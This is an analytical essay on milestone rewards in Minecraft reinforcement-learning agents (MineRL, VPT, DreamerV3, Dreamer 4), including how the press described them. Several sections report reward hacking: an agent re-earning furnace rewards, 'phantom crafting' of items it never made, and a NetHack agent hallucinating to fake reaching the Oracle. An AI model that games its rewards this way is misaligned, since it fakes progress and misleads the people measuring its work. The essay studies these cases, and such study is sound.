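In a normal episode, it is hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing milestone rewards or only the diamond, because either goal would lead it to chop trees, make pickaxes and dig. The difference shows when a bug, a quirk of the reward or a deliberate test makes the two goals call for different actions. In two documented cases, a faulty reward function gave rewards for items when the agent had made no progress, which left it open to exploitation. In a third case, the reward was for a real item, but the quickest way to get it made the next item harder to get. Researchers have also put the trained VPT agent in unusual situations, where it sometimes followed its usual routine even when that no longer made sense.

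### Paying for the same item twice

The 2019 MineRL competition began with a fault in its milestone reward. The ObtainDiamond task was supposed to reward each item only once. A participant reported in the forum thread *Repeated reward for logs and furnace* that version 0.2.4 of the software gave 32 points every time the number of furnaces in the inventory went from 0 to 1. An agent could place its furnace, break it, pick it up and earn the reward again. At ten seconds a cycle, it would earn 1,024 points, the same as for a diamond, in less than five and a half minutes.

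The organisers confirmed the fault and fixed it in October 2019. In *MineRL 0.2.5 Released!*, they blamed it for "arbitrarily high rewards on the leaderboard". In *Announcement - Round 1 Scores*, they told teams to retrain their agents, gave each team five more submissions and started a "Round 1.5", keeping the old scores only as an archive.

The impossible scores don't show that any agent had learned to farm furnaces. Version 0.2.5 also fixed a problem that had kept submitted agents from equipping a wooden pickaxe, which they needed to mine cobblestone for a furnace. The fault also rewarded ordinary play, since an agent that turned all its logs into planks earned another point for the next log it chopped.

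Some of the excess came from miscounting. In *It seems the server is using ObtainDiamondDense env for evaluation*, a participant pointed out that an agent with no crafting commands had scored up to 8 or 10 in some episodes, when it should have earned only one point, for its first log. An organiser explained in *How is the "reward" on leaderboard page computed?* that the live scores were double what they should have been. Four or five logs at 2 points each would account for the 8 or 10.

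### Rules against farming

The dense version of ObtainDiamond in MineRL deliberately rewards agents every time they obtain an item, while the ordinary version, which the competition used for scoring, rewards each type of item only once. If every copy counts, one log is worth 1 point, the four planks made from it are worth 8, and the eight sticks made from those are worth 32, for a total of 41 points per log. An agent could therefore match the diamond's reward by turning 25 logs into 200 sticks, without ever making a pickaxe. Doing the same in the ordinary version would earn 7 points.

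The once-only rule stops this, but as Mao and colleagues point out, it also gives no reward for the extra materials that the agent needs for its tools. Capping the number of rewarded copies, as in the shaped reward that Kanervisto and colleagues tested, is a compromise. VPT's reward combines caps with division by quantity, but Baker and colleagues deliberately left diamonds and diamond pickaxes uncapped so that the agent would keep going after making its first diamond pickaxe. Caps require more knowledge from the designer than a once-only reward, because they involve specifying quantities as well as items.

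DreamerV3's environment needed a different safeguard because its reward also covers health. According to PyPI, the agent loses 0.01 points for each health point lost and gains 0.01 for each one recovered. If the environment rewarded only recovery, an agent could increase its reward by repeatedly getting hurt and healing. Because the two amounts are equal, the net reward for each cycle is zero, or slightly negative with discounting, since the injury comes first.

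### Phantom crafting

None of these rules helps if the reward function counts an item the agent doesn't have. This happened during the development of VPT, according to Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers.

Minecraft's crafting menu includes a recipe book. When a player clicks on an item in it, the game moves the ingredients into the crafting grid. If the agent clicked on an item and closed the menu before the grid filled up, the item appeared in its inventory anyway. The agent had spent no materials, the game had recorded no crafting event, and the item was unusable. But the reward function counted the item as obtained because it was in the inventory, so the agent received the reward.

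This is a clear reward exploit, but it can't earn unlimited points, because VPT's reward gives 1 point for the first crafting table, real or phantom, and none for later ones. An agent with a phantom table can't place it, so it can't make a wooden pickaxe, and without that it can't mine cobblestone or get anything later in the chain. Logs, planks, sticks and the table are together worth 4 of the 40 points for a complete chain.

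An algorithm built to maximise reward can give up 36 points for one easy point because a real table is worth more than a phantom only to an agent that goes on to use it. Suppose the later items are worth 20 points to an agent that reaches them. If the agent reaches them after one real table in 1,000, the real table's advantage is 0.02 points, which errors in the agent's estimates can easily hide. If it reaches them half the time, the advantage is 10 points.

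#### Why one model avoided it

The agent trained from VPT's early-game model didn't get stuck this way. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers hypothesized that this model was more inclined to gather materials and make tools properly because the videos it learned from showed people doing so in the first minutes of a game. It was then more likely to make a usable table and discover what came next. Once an agent regularly reaches the later rewards, phantom crafting lowers its total score, so training should discourage it.

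The explanation is plausible, but the models differed less than the 2026 account implies. The early-game model was the foundation model with extra training on early play, whereas the account describes it as trained only on the opening minutes. Before reinforcement learning, it still made only about one crafting table every two hours.

#### How much phantom crafting explains

Dharna and colleagues also suspect that phantom crafting was the main reason training from the foundation model failed. They write that the resulting agent didn't learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. That conflicts with the 2022 results, in which the agent trained from the foundation model got as far as iron ore and furnaces. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, so that agent must have made real crafting tables in at least some episodes. Baker and colleagues instead blamed the smelting step for its failure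 to go further.

The two papers may be describing different training runs. Or the agent in the published run may have made phantom *furnaces*, which would have earned the furnace reward but left the agent with nothing to smelt in. This would fit the point where it got stuck, but neither paper reports it. Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers, so the 2026 account probably draws on first-hand knowledge. But it gives no figures for how often the agent used the glitch, and the 2022 paper doesn't mention the glitch at all.

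Dharna and colleagues also describe an exploit in NetHack that had no such drawback. An agent had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon, but it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the environment counted the task as complete. The agent was credited with success in 40% of its attempts, and it lost nothing by faking the goal because the task had no further steps.

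In Minecraft, the later milestones give the agent a reason to make the earlier items properly, provided that it can reach them. No milestone follows the last item, the diamond pickaxe, so the agent has no such reason to make it properly. A phantom diamond pickaxe would have been worth 8 points, with no limit on how many the agent could collect.

### Leaving the crafting table behind

The reward can also mislead an agent when every item is real. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agent that has just made a wooden pickaxe. It will soon need a crafting table again to make a stone pickaxe, so it should spend a few seconds breaking the table and picking it up. But the next reward is for cobblestone, and the fastest way to get that is to dig straight down and leave the table behind.

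By a rough calculation, picking up the table increases the agent's expected discounted reward if the agent goes on to make a stone pickaxe more than about 17% of the time. This assumes that picking up the table takes 60 actions and that an agent without it needs an extra 500 actions to go back or build another. It also counts only the full cobblestone reward and the stone pickaxe reward, which are worth 1 point each. At VPT's discount factor of 0.999, the 60-action delay reduces the value of the cobblestone reward by about 6%, and the 500-action delay reduces the value of the stone pickaxe reward by about 39%.

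An agent that has never made a stone pickaxe therefore estimates that leaving the table is the better choice, and leaving makes it harder to learn to make one. This is a poor local incentive rather than a reward exploit, because the agent does get the cobblestone. It affects agents most while they are still learning.

Baker and colleagues describe this as a property of the reward and don't report an agent that got stuck there. Their finished agent had learned to return to crafting tables it had placed earlier. In a later experiment by Jucys and colleagues, it made a wooden pickaxe, then broke its crafting table and picked it up. Dharna and colleagues credit this behavior to the human videos used to train VPT, since people generally don't leave behind tools they will need. An agent that learned only from rewards would have to discover this habit for itself.

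### Habits of the finished agent

Jucys and colleagues tested the finished VPT agent by changing what it had or what it saw. In one test, they started it with enough logs for a crafting table. In one episode, it ran around, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went to look for trees. This looks like habit, since nearly all its training episodes had started with chopping wood. But the team needed more than 500 further episodes to see it again, and in most of those the agent used the logs and carried on with the task.

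In another test, a tree's trunk was replaced with a villager in brown clothes, held in place under the leaves by invisible blocks. In about 30% of episodes the agent punched the villager to death, which took around 20 punches and earned no reward. Jucys and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. The agent seems to have mistaken the villager for a trunk, so this is better evidence of how it recognises trees than of which rewards it pursues.

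In the test most directly relevant to the diamond, Jucys and colleagues gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. A diamond is worth about 21 times as much as a log in VPT's reward, but the agent normally starts an episode by chopping a tree. It went for the tree in the first run and the ore in the second. Jucys and colleagues describe the outcome as random and offer the test as an anecdote rather than proof of how the agent decides.

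Two runs are too few to show whether the agent was following a learned order. VPT picks its actions at random, weighted by probabilities, so it can behave differently in identical situations. One choice of each kind is compatible with the agent going for the ore anywhere from about 1% to 99% of the time. The run that ended at the ore suggests that the agent wasn't bound to a fixed order.

Going to the tree first wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. VPT was trained to make a diamond pickaxe, so the agent still needed wood for sticks and a crafting table, and it could have come back for the ore. If chopping four logs took 240 actions, discounting would reduce the diamond's value by about 21%, or 0.57 points. Mining the ore first would still be better, but by much less than one would expect from the 21-to-1 difference in rewards.

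A more informative version of the test would record whether the agent returned for the diamond after chopping the tree. If it regularly walked away from the ore, that would be good evidence of habit. The test would also need far more runs, but a full episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time, according to Jucys and colleagues, so 500 episodes would take around 125 hours on one processor.

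## What did "from scratch" mean for DreamerV3?

DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent from DeepMind and the University of Toronto, collected diamonds without the videos of human play that VPT had needed. Its developers describe this as learning "from scratch". The agent started with untrained neural networks and learned only from its own play, but it earned a reward for each of the twelve items leading to the diamond. It could also make each item that required crafting or smelting with a single command. Other algorithms had the same rewards and commands but found no diamonds in the same amount of training, so DreamerV3's success can't be due to the rewards alone.

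### Learning from imagined play

DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a group of neural networks that predict what will happen after each action. It then trains its policy on sequences that the world model makes up. Hafner and colleagues describe a cycle that runs throughout training:

1. The agent plays the game, and the program stores its observations, actions and rewards.
2. The world model learns from this stored play. It compresses each observation into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the original image and inventory from the code.
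3. Starting from stored moments, the world model generates imagined sequences of 15 steps, in which the policy chooses the actions.
4. A network called the *critic* learns to estimate future reward from these sequences. The policy becomes more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

Fifteen steps is only three-quarters of a second of play, so most milestones lie far beyond the end of an imagined sequence. The critic's estimates fill the gap. The value of an imagined sequence from step t onwards is

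R_t = r_t + γ · c_t · [(1 − λ) · v_{t+1} + λ · R_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward, and c_t is the prediction of whether the episode continues (1 if it does, 0 if it ends). v_{t+1} is the critic's estimate for the next step, γ is the discount factor, and λ is 0.95. At the end of the sequence, the critic's estimate replaces the rewards that would follow. The value of an iron pickaxe can therefore spread back to earlier situations over many rounds of training, even though no imagined sequence covers the whole route.

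This gives the agent a lot of practice from each rare success. The program trains on each stored step about 32 times. If each of those uses starts an imagined sequence, the policy gets about 480 imagined steps for each real one.

But the world model learns about rewards from real play. Until the agent gets its first diamond, the model has no example of a reward for one. Imagination helps the agent exploit a milestone only after the agent has reached it by chance in the game.

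### What the team supplied

The abstract describes DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula". *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, the version Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, adds "to our knowledge" but otherwise keeps the claim.

The claim that DreamerV3 used no human data is accurate. In the main text, "curricula" means adaptive curricula, such as the automatic one that Kanitscheider and colleagues used in 2021. The claim about curricula is also accurate, because DreamerV3 had no schedule of tasks and all twelve rewards were available from the start.

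"From scratch" is more ambiguous. Hafner and colleagues add in a figure caption that earlier approaches needed "human data or domain-specific heuristics", implying that DreamerV3 needed neither. Yet in the first version of the paper, from January 2023, they describe the agent's list of actions as "specific to the diamond task". The table shows what they built into the task.

| What the team supplied | What it removed from the problem |
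|---|---|
| 1 point for each of 12 items, once per episode | Having to reach a diamond by luck before learning anything |
| 0.01 points lost or regained with health | Learning to avoid injury only from its effect on later milestones |
| A record of the highest count of each item so far | Having to remember which rewards it had already earned |
| Single commands for crafting, smelting, placing and equipping | Working the menus and ignoring irrelevant recipes |
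| Much faster block breaking | Holding the attack button for many steps in a row |
| A jump key that stays down for 200 milliseconds | Choosing to jump on consecutive steps |
| A camera that tilts at most 60 degrees up or down | Learning not to stare at the sky or the ground |
| Episodes of up to 30 minutes that continue after the diamond ore breaks | Racing to pick up the diamond before the episode ended |

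#### Breaking blocks

Faster block breaking probably mattered most at the start of training. At normal speed, a log takes 60 consecutive attacks. A random policy that chooses evenly among DreamerV3's 25 actions would make them with probability (1/25)^60, or about 1 in 10^84. The first version of the paper gives a speed multiplier of 100, which should let the agent break a log in one step. A random policy would then have a 1 in 25 chance of breaking a log at each step when facing a tree within reach. Without this change, the agent would never have earned the reward for logs.

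Even a well-trained DreamerV3 would have trouble holding down the attack button. Its policy always includes a 1% chance of choosing an action at random, so it could complete 60 attacks in a row at most 56% of the time, and the 250 attacks that some blocks take at most 9% of the time. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a future agent could learn how long to repeat each action.

Faster digging also helps later on, because the agent can search far more rock in 30 minutes. This makes DreamerV3's results hard to compare with the times humans take to get a diamond.

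#### Crafting

The agent can make eight of the twelve rewarded items with a single command once it has the materials and any table or furnace it needs. A random policy issues each command about once every 25 steps, or a little over a second. The agent has to chop or dig for the other four items, which are logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds.

The action list on PyPI for DreamerV3's environment leaves out MineRL's commands for crafting axes and torches, which use up sticks and other materials. Every item the agent can craft or smelt earns a reward, so the action list contains much of the same information as the reward list.

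The agent still had to learn what the reward list leaves out, such as how many cobblestones a furnace takes, and it had to find iron and diamonds without dying.

#### Inputs and health

The team gave DreamerV3 a less helpful inventory than MineRL normally does. MineRL's covers 18 items, most of them on the route to the diamond, while DreamerV3's covers 391. The record of highest counts covers the same 391 items and doesn't mark the twelve that earn rewards. Across the 40 runs in the first version of the paper, the agents came across 116 different items, so most of the kinds of items they picked up or made earned no reward.

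The record makes the rewards much easier for the world model to predict, because the agent earns its point for a log exactly when the record's log entry rises from 0 to 1.

The health reward is small. By PyPI's figures, an agent that loses all 20 health points loses 0.2 in reward, a fifth of the reward for one stick. Hafner and colleagues did not test whether the health reward helped.

#### When the episode ends

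MineRL's original environment ended an episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. Sometimes the diamond went straight into the inventory, but other times it fell on the ground and the episode ended before the agent could collect it. According to Hafner and colleagues, many successful episodes therefore went unrewarded. They removed this rule and raised the time limit from 15 minutes to 30.

They kept the rule that death ends the episode, which made the task harder than VPT's, where the agent could continue after dying. Ryu and colleagues measured the effect of such rules with their agent, Mirror, which made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of 128 hour-long episodes in which it could continue after death. When they rescored the same episodes under DreamerV3's rules, cutting each one off after 30 minutes or at the first death, the rate dropped to 8.6%.

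### How often it found diamonds

In the first version of the paper, 24 of 40 training runs produced at least one diamond within 100 million steps. The earliest came after 29 million steps and the median after 74 million, or about six weeks of play. The runs produced 50 diamond episodes in total, with no more than six in any run. Even the measure of success followed the designer's list, because the team counted an episode only if the agent completed all twelve milestones. Agents occasionally found a diamond by breaking a chest in a village, but those episodes didn't count.

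In a 2024 revision, all ten runs of an improved DreamerV3 found a diamond within 100 million steps. Hafner and colleagues also trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms on the same task. The scores in the table come from their paper, and Ryu and colleagues read the crafting-table figures from one of its charts.

| Algorithm | Episodes with a crafting table after about 10 million steps | Average score after 100 million steps (maximum about 12) | Runs that found a diamond |
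|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 91.3% | 9.1 | All |
| IMPALA | 61.8% | 7.1 | None |
| Rainbow | 65.4% | 6.3 | None |
| PPO | 69.8% | 5.1 | None |

The paper describes DreamerV3 as finding diamonds "reliably", which is true of training runs but not of episodes. At the end of training, the agent got a diamond in 0.4% of episodes, or 1 in 250. If those episodes lasted the full 30 minutes, that would be one diamond for every 125 hours of play.

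The two results are compatible because a training run contains many attempts. A run of 100 million steps includes at least 2,778 episodes. If the average success rate were 0.1% per episode, the run would have a 94% chance of producing at least one diamond.

The average score is also a poor guide to how well the agent finds diamonds. At a rate of 0.4%, diamonds contribute only 0.004 points to DreamerV3's 9.1. Nearly all of its two-point lead over IMPALA comes from getting the earlier items more often.

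### What the other algorithms add

IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO all trained with the milestone rewards, the crafting commands and the faster block breaking. Hafner and colleagues also tuned each algorithm's learning rate and exploration bonus. Some of these agents got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond in 100 million steps, so the help built into the task wasn't enough on its own.

DreamerV3's world model is the obvious explanation for its lead, but the Minecraft results don't isolate the model's effect, because the algorithms also differ in their networks and in how much they reuse stored play. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that the agent depended more on learning to reconstruct its observations than on learning to predict rewards. This suggests that it can learn much about how a world works without a designer's rewards, though it needs them to decide what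 to do.

They also don't show that the other algorithms could never find a diamond. The PPO agent that won the 2021 Intro track found diamonds, but with 25 times as much training and a more elaborate reward.

The comparison shows that milestones weren't sufficient, but not whether they were necessary, because every agent had them. The early results suggest that the set-up as a whole helped the agents a lot. After about 10 million steps, even PPO was making a crafting table in 70% of episodes, whereas VPT's initially untrained agent, which had item rewards but used a mouse and keyboard, never learned to collect logs reliably.

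But easier controls weren't decisive by themselves. Under DreamerV3's episode rules, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of episodes after about 10 million steps, compared with 1.7% for DreamerV3. Mirror didn't have DreamerV3's crafting commands or faster block breaking, but it had AI-generated videos to follow and a program that chose its next item. Neither agent had found a diamond by then.

The controls also complicate Hafner and colleagues' comparison of computing resources. They point out that both agents trained for nine days, DreamerV3 on one GPU and VPT on 720, but VPT was learning a harder version of the task. The first version of their paper also understated VPT's results. It gave VPT's success rate for diamonds as 2.5%, which was its rate for diamond *pickaxes*. VPT found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes.

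### How the press described the rewards

*Nature* published a news story alongside the paper in April 2025. Slashdot's *AI Masters Minecraft* summarised the news under a headline saying that the program had found diamonds "Without Being Taught". The story also appeared in Scientific American as *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*. Its text is more informative than either headline, explaining that Dreamer received a "plus one" reward for each of twelve steps, which prompted it to choose actions more likely to lead to a diamond.

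The same story contrasts Dreamer with earlier systems that researchers had led "through the steps", and describes Dreamer as exploring everything about the game on its own. Rewarding each step is arguably a way of leading an agent through the steps, so these passages are hard to reconcile.

Other outlets made the agent sound more independent than it was:

- ZME Science wrote that Dreamer had "zero guidance" and began with only the game's rules and a goal, then mentioned small rewards for progress. In fact, the agent had to learn the rules from experience, and the rewards were its only indication of the goal.
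- heise online's *Study* reported that the system succeeded without any special training for the game. The team did use its standard settings, but it trained a separate agent on Minecraft for 100 million steps.
- eWeek's *AI Cracks Minecraft’s Toughest Challenge Without Help From Humans* described the agent as learning "without any direct instruction". This is defensible if instruction means demonstrations or written advice, but the headline goes further.

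Scimex's *Artificial intelligence successfully plays Minecraft* stayed closer to the paper. It specified that the system used no human training data and described a task with many steps and only sparse rewards.

The *Nature* story also attributes to Hafner the estimate that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond. This is easy to misread, because nine days is how long a whole training run took on one GPU, with 64 copies of the game running at once. On the project's website, Hafner and colleagues put the first diamond at 30 million steps, or 17 days of playing time.

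### Is rewarding each step the same as teaching?

Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site, argued about the headline after suddenlybananas (2025) posted *DeepMind program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught*, which drew 169 comments. One commenter, 827a, argued that if developers write a reward for every step, "you are teaching the AI how to do it". 827a called the headline unethical and the paper's phrase "without human data or curricula" academic malpractice, but acknowledged that the paper disclosed the rewards. Another commenter, toxik, complained that such results come almost entirely from engineering the environment and the rewards, and that the agent couldn't even learn to hold down a button.

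Hafner joined the thread and used "from scratch" in a narrower sense, to mean that the agent learned by interacting with the game, with no external data. This was partly to correct a commenter who thought Dreamer had watched an explanatory video. Hafner openly described the twelve rewards, said they still left a lot for the agent to discover, and gave the world model some of the credit for the agent's success.

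The charge of malpractice seems unfair. The paper lists the rewards and explains the change to block breaking, and its first version names faster block breaking as a limitation. "Without human data or curricula" is also accurate as researchers on this task would understand it. The rewarded items follow the MineRL competition's list, so they gave DreamerV3 no special advantage over earlier agents. But Hafner and colleagues changed the reward amounts, actions, inputs, block-breaking speed and time limit, so the competition's standard justifies only the choice of rewarded items.

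The critics have a much better case against the headline. A milestone reward confirms that an agent has just done something useful, though it doesn't show the agent how to do it. For crafted items, this is close to teaching, because the agent only has to try a command while carrying the right materials. But to find iron or diamonds, the agent still has to do nearly all of the work itself. "Without being shown how to play", which also appears in the news story, is more accurate than "without being taught".

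Some commenters defended the result by comparing the agent with people. One pointed out that people also get rewarded for these steps when they learn the game. Several admitted they hadn't known to hold down the mouse button when they first tried to break a block, and one had given up after ten minutes. FrustratedMonky recalled that in an early version of Minecraft nobody knew how to make a pickaxe, so players took the game's code apart and posted guides.

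These stories make the faster block breaking look more reasonable, since people often need the same hint. But if human players needed guides to work out the recipes, an agent that receives a point for every correct item has a considerable advantage over a player who has to work out the chain alone.

YeGoblynQueenne raised a different objection, that the approach won't work outside games because the real world seldom provides such clear rewards. Hafner replied that models trained on images and text could already judge success at many tasks. A developer would give the model recent images and a description of the task and ask whether the agent had completed it, instead of writing code to detect each success. For a task as long as getting a diamond, though, somebody would still have to decide which intermediate steps to describe, unless the model could work those out too.

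## Did learning from recorded play remove the need for an item list?

Learning from recorded play has not yet removed the need for an item list. Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind presented in September 2025, was the first agent to get diamonds after learning from recorded play alone. It did not play the game during training, so nobody had to reward it for collecting items as it played. But its developers used a list of tasks to label the recordings and to choose which parts the agent should imitate. In every test episode, they also gave the finished agent a sequence of prompts naming what to do next. Dreamer 4 therefore still depended on the item hierarchy during testing, whereas VPT no longer did, because its finished agent played without prompts.

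### Learning without touching the game

The recordings came from the contractors OpenAI had hired for VPT. They run to 2,541 hours and include the video, the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of game events such as mining cobblestone or crafting a tool. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* limits the agent to these recordings because trial and error is often unsafe or slow outside a game. Danijar Hafner, the paper's lead author, said on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that a partly trained humanoid robot, for example, would fall and break itself.

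Dreamer 4 trained in three phases:

1. A *world model* learned to predict the next video frame from up to 9.6 seconds of earlier video and the player's actions. DreamerV3 also had a world model, but it saw small images and learned from its own play.
2. The team added an input that names one of 20 tasks. The network learned to predict what the player would do next and whether the player would complete the task.
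3. The policy practised inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings. The network's own predictions of success supplied the rewards.

In the second phase, the network minimised

−Σ log p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) − Σ log p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ)

where both sums run from the current step (n = 0) to eight steps ahead. Here a is the player's action, r is the reward for the current task, and hₜ is the network's summary of recent play and that task. The first sum is ordinary behavioural cloning, and the second trains the reward model.

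The world model itself did not receive the task as input. If it had, it might have learned that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to mine one, and the agent would have practised in a simulated world where diamonds were too easy to find.

In the third phase, the training algorithm compared each imagined action's outcome with what the network had expected. It then minimised

L = ½ · avg₋[log π(a | s)] − ½ · avg₊[log π(a | s)] + 0.3 · avg[KL(π, π_prior)]

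The first average covers actions that turned out worse than expected, which become less likely, and the second covers actions that turned out at least as well as expected, which become more likely. The size of the difference has no effect, so tasks with large returns don't dominate tasks with small ones.

The last term keeps the policy close to π_prior, a frozen copy of the policy cloned from human play. VPT had a similar penalty but measured the divergence in the other direction. Suppose people do something 0.1% of the time and the new policy does it 10% of the time. The divergence is then 0.37 in Dreamer 4's direction and 0.10 in VPT's, so Dreamer 4's penalty discourages unusual behaviour more strongly. This is useful when the agent practises in a simulation that is reliable only for behaviour close to what people did.

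As an example of what can go wrong, Hafner told TalkRL that the agent tried making pickaxes in imagination from kinds of rock that don't work in the real game. None of the players had ever tried this, so the world model had no data showing that it would fail, and predicted that it would work.

### Twenty tasks taken from the event log

The team defined the 20 tasks by picking events from the game log. Twelve match the twelve milestones that DreamerV3 was rewarded for, and another is mining coal. The other seven are placing a crafting table, placing a furnace, opening each of these, and using each of the three pickaxes. MineRL's reward list doesn't include these seven.

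The agent can earn each task's yes-or-no reward only while that task is current. This avoids the conflict between cautious and bold policies that milestone rewards can create. When the task is to mine a diamond, an agent gains nothing by playing safe and making another pickaxe. But it also has no incentive to prepare for the next task, so something else has to link the tasks.

The list also determined what the agent imitated. Half of the training sequences were a random sample of the recordings, and the other half were sequences in which the player completed one of the 20 tasks. The agent imitated only the sequences with completed tasks. The world model learned to predict video only from the random sample, because training it on the successes would have made its predictions too optimistic.

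This selection mattered because much of the footage has little to do with diamonds. The contractors also built houses and elaborate bases. Ryu and colleagues later divided 2,212 hours of VPT recordings by subgoal and found 153 hours of play leading up to cobblestone but only 9.5 hours leading up to a diamond.

### The prompt sequence

During a test episode, Dreamer 4 received 25 prompts in a fixed order, each with a count. The table groups them by the tool they lead to.

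| Goal | Prompts, in order |
|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | Mine 10 logs; craft 20 planks; craft 1 crafting table; place it; craft 4 sticks; craft 1 wooden pickaxe; use it once |
| Stone pickaxe | Mine 3 cobblestones; craft 4 planks; craft 1 crafting table; place it; craft 4 sticks; craft 1 stone pickaxe; use it once |
| Iron pickaxe | Mine 3 iron ore; mine 8 cobblestones; craft 4 planks; craft 1 crafting table; place it; craft 1 furnace; craft 3 iron ingots; craft 2 sticks; craft 1 iron pickaxe; use it once |
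| Diamond | Mine diamonds, with no limit |

The counts must refer to items rather than crafting actions, since making planks 20 times would take 20 logs and the agent has only ten. They also give the agent the quantities it needs, which it would have to discover for itself under MineRL's reward. For cobblestone, the prompts specify three and then eight, the amounts required for the stone pickaxe and the furnace.

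Dreamer 4's sequence also avoids the problem of the abandoned crafting table by having the agent make a new one at each of the three stages. VPT's reward could make it worthwhile to leave the table behind, and a reward for a single task gives an agent even less reason to pick it up. Each new table takes four planks, and the ten logs at the start are enough for all three.

Dreamer 4's approach looks a lot like the subtask pipelines of the MineRL competitions, and its opening steps are almost the same as those in ForgER's extracted chain. The main difference is that Dreamer 4 uses a single network for all tasks instead of a separate controller for each.

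The agent doesn't choose the next prompt. Hafner described the sequence to TalkRL as a "prompt ladder" that specifies how often the agent should accomplish each task before moving on. Some program must therefore keep count, but as Ryu and colleagues point out, the Dreamer 4 team hasn't published how the program decides that a task is complete. Hafner thought a release of the code was unlikely. An inventory count would be enough for cobblestone but not for "use the stone pickaxe". The program may read the same game events that labelled the recordings, or it may rely on the agent's learned reward model. If it reads the game events, the agent benefits from information that it doesn't receive as input.

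The current prompt acts as a memory. The network can look back only 9.6 seconds, but the prompt indicates how far the agent has got in an hour-long episode.

When the interviewer asked whether this was a form of curriculum training, Hafner replied that it was "not quite a curriculum", because the agent trains on all the tasks in parallel and in equal amounts. That is accurate for training, but at test time the agent follows a schedule of tasks that people wrote. The 2019 MineRL rules, which allowed a hierarchy only if the agent learned when to switch, would probably have banned this schedule.

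The project page for *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* emphasises that the agent chooses over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions "from raw pixels", but doesn't mention the prompts or the task list. The paper prints both in an appendix and explains in the main text that the prompts guide the agent. However, its comparison of different agents' set-ups lists only the image as Dreamer 4's input.

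### What the agent achieved with and without tasks

The team tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting with an empty inventory in a random world. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent got each item. The last row gives the average time to the first log, counting only episodes in which the agent got one.

| | Cloning, no task | Cloning | World model and cloning, no task | World model and cloning | Dreamer 4 |
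|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 71.4 | 97.3 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 33.8 | 86.5 | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 8.8 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 3.6 | 26.5 | 22.0 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 4.0 | 16.2 | 28.0 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
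| Minutes to first log | 11.9 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven episodes, or 0.7%, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 1.4%. The same agent without the third phase, practice in the world model, found none. If the two were equally good at finding diamonds, the chance that all seven successes came from Dreamer 4 would be less than 1%, so the practice probably helped with diamonds. It clearly helped with iron pickaxes.

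Dreamer 4 did worst at finding diamonds, the step where its prompts helped least. The last prompt is to mine diamonds, but it doesn't break the search into smaller steps. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, after 13 minutes on average, but found a diamond in only about 1 in 40 of those episodes. VPT's finished agent found a diamond in about 1 in 4 of the episodes where it made an iron pickaxe, although its episodes lasted only ten minutes.

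#### What the "notask" versions lack

The paper's "notask" versions received no task input during training and no prompts during testing. This cut the rate for stone pickaxes from 53.8% to 8.8% with cloning alone, and from 89.4% to 38.4% with the world model.

The times suggest that much of this gap comes from whether the agent was given a task rather than from skill. The cloned agent without a task took 12 minutes on average to get its first log, compared with less than two minutes for the version with prompts. Chopping a tree takes a few seconds, and both agents had learned it from the same players, so the agent without prompts was presumably spending most of its time on other things.

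The prompts also changed the order in which agents did things. Both versions without prompts made a furnace in more episodes than they found iron ore. Every version with prompts found iron ore in more episodes than it made a furnace, as expected, since the ore comes first in the prompt sequence. This is why the world-model agent without prompts made more furnaces than the cloned agent with them, although it made fewer stone pickaxes.

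The cloned "notask" agent still depended on the item list, because it learned only from sequences in which players completed one of the 20 tasks. The world-model version presumably learned from the same selection, though the paper doesn't describe it separately. The comparison therefore leaves out part of the list's contribution, and an agent that imitated random stretches of the recordings might have done even worse.

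The gap could also exaggerate the value of having the items in the right order. A player standing in front of a tree may be about to chop it or walk past it, and an agent that isn't told which will learn a mixture of the two. Any label for the player's goal would reduce this confusion, even one that didn't come from a list of items. To separate the benefit of labels from the benefit of the order, the team could have given the trained agent its prompts in a different order, or prompted it for a diamond throughout. It reports neither test. It also doesn't report putting a version without tasks through the third phase, so we can't tell how much the 20 separate rewards added there.

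#### The comparison with VPT

The paper's main comparison is with the version of VPT that learned from videos without rewards. That agent had no prompts, so the fair comparison is with the paper's own agents when they are given no task, as the Dreamer 4 team acknowledges for the cloned agent. Those agents still do much better than VPT. Without a task, the cloned agent made a crafting table in 64% of episodes, compared with 5% for VPT. The claim that Dreamer 4 needed 100 times less data is weaker, because it counts all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues collected. They kept only about 70,000 hours for training, which makes the ratio about 28.

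### Could the recordings have replaced the rewards?

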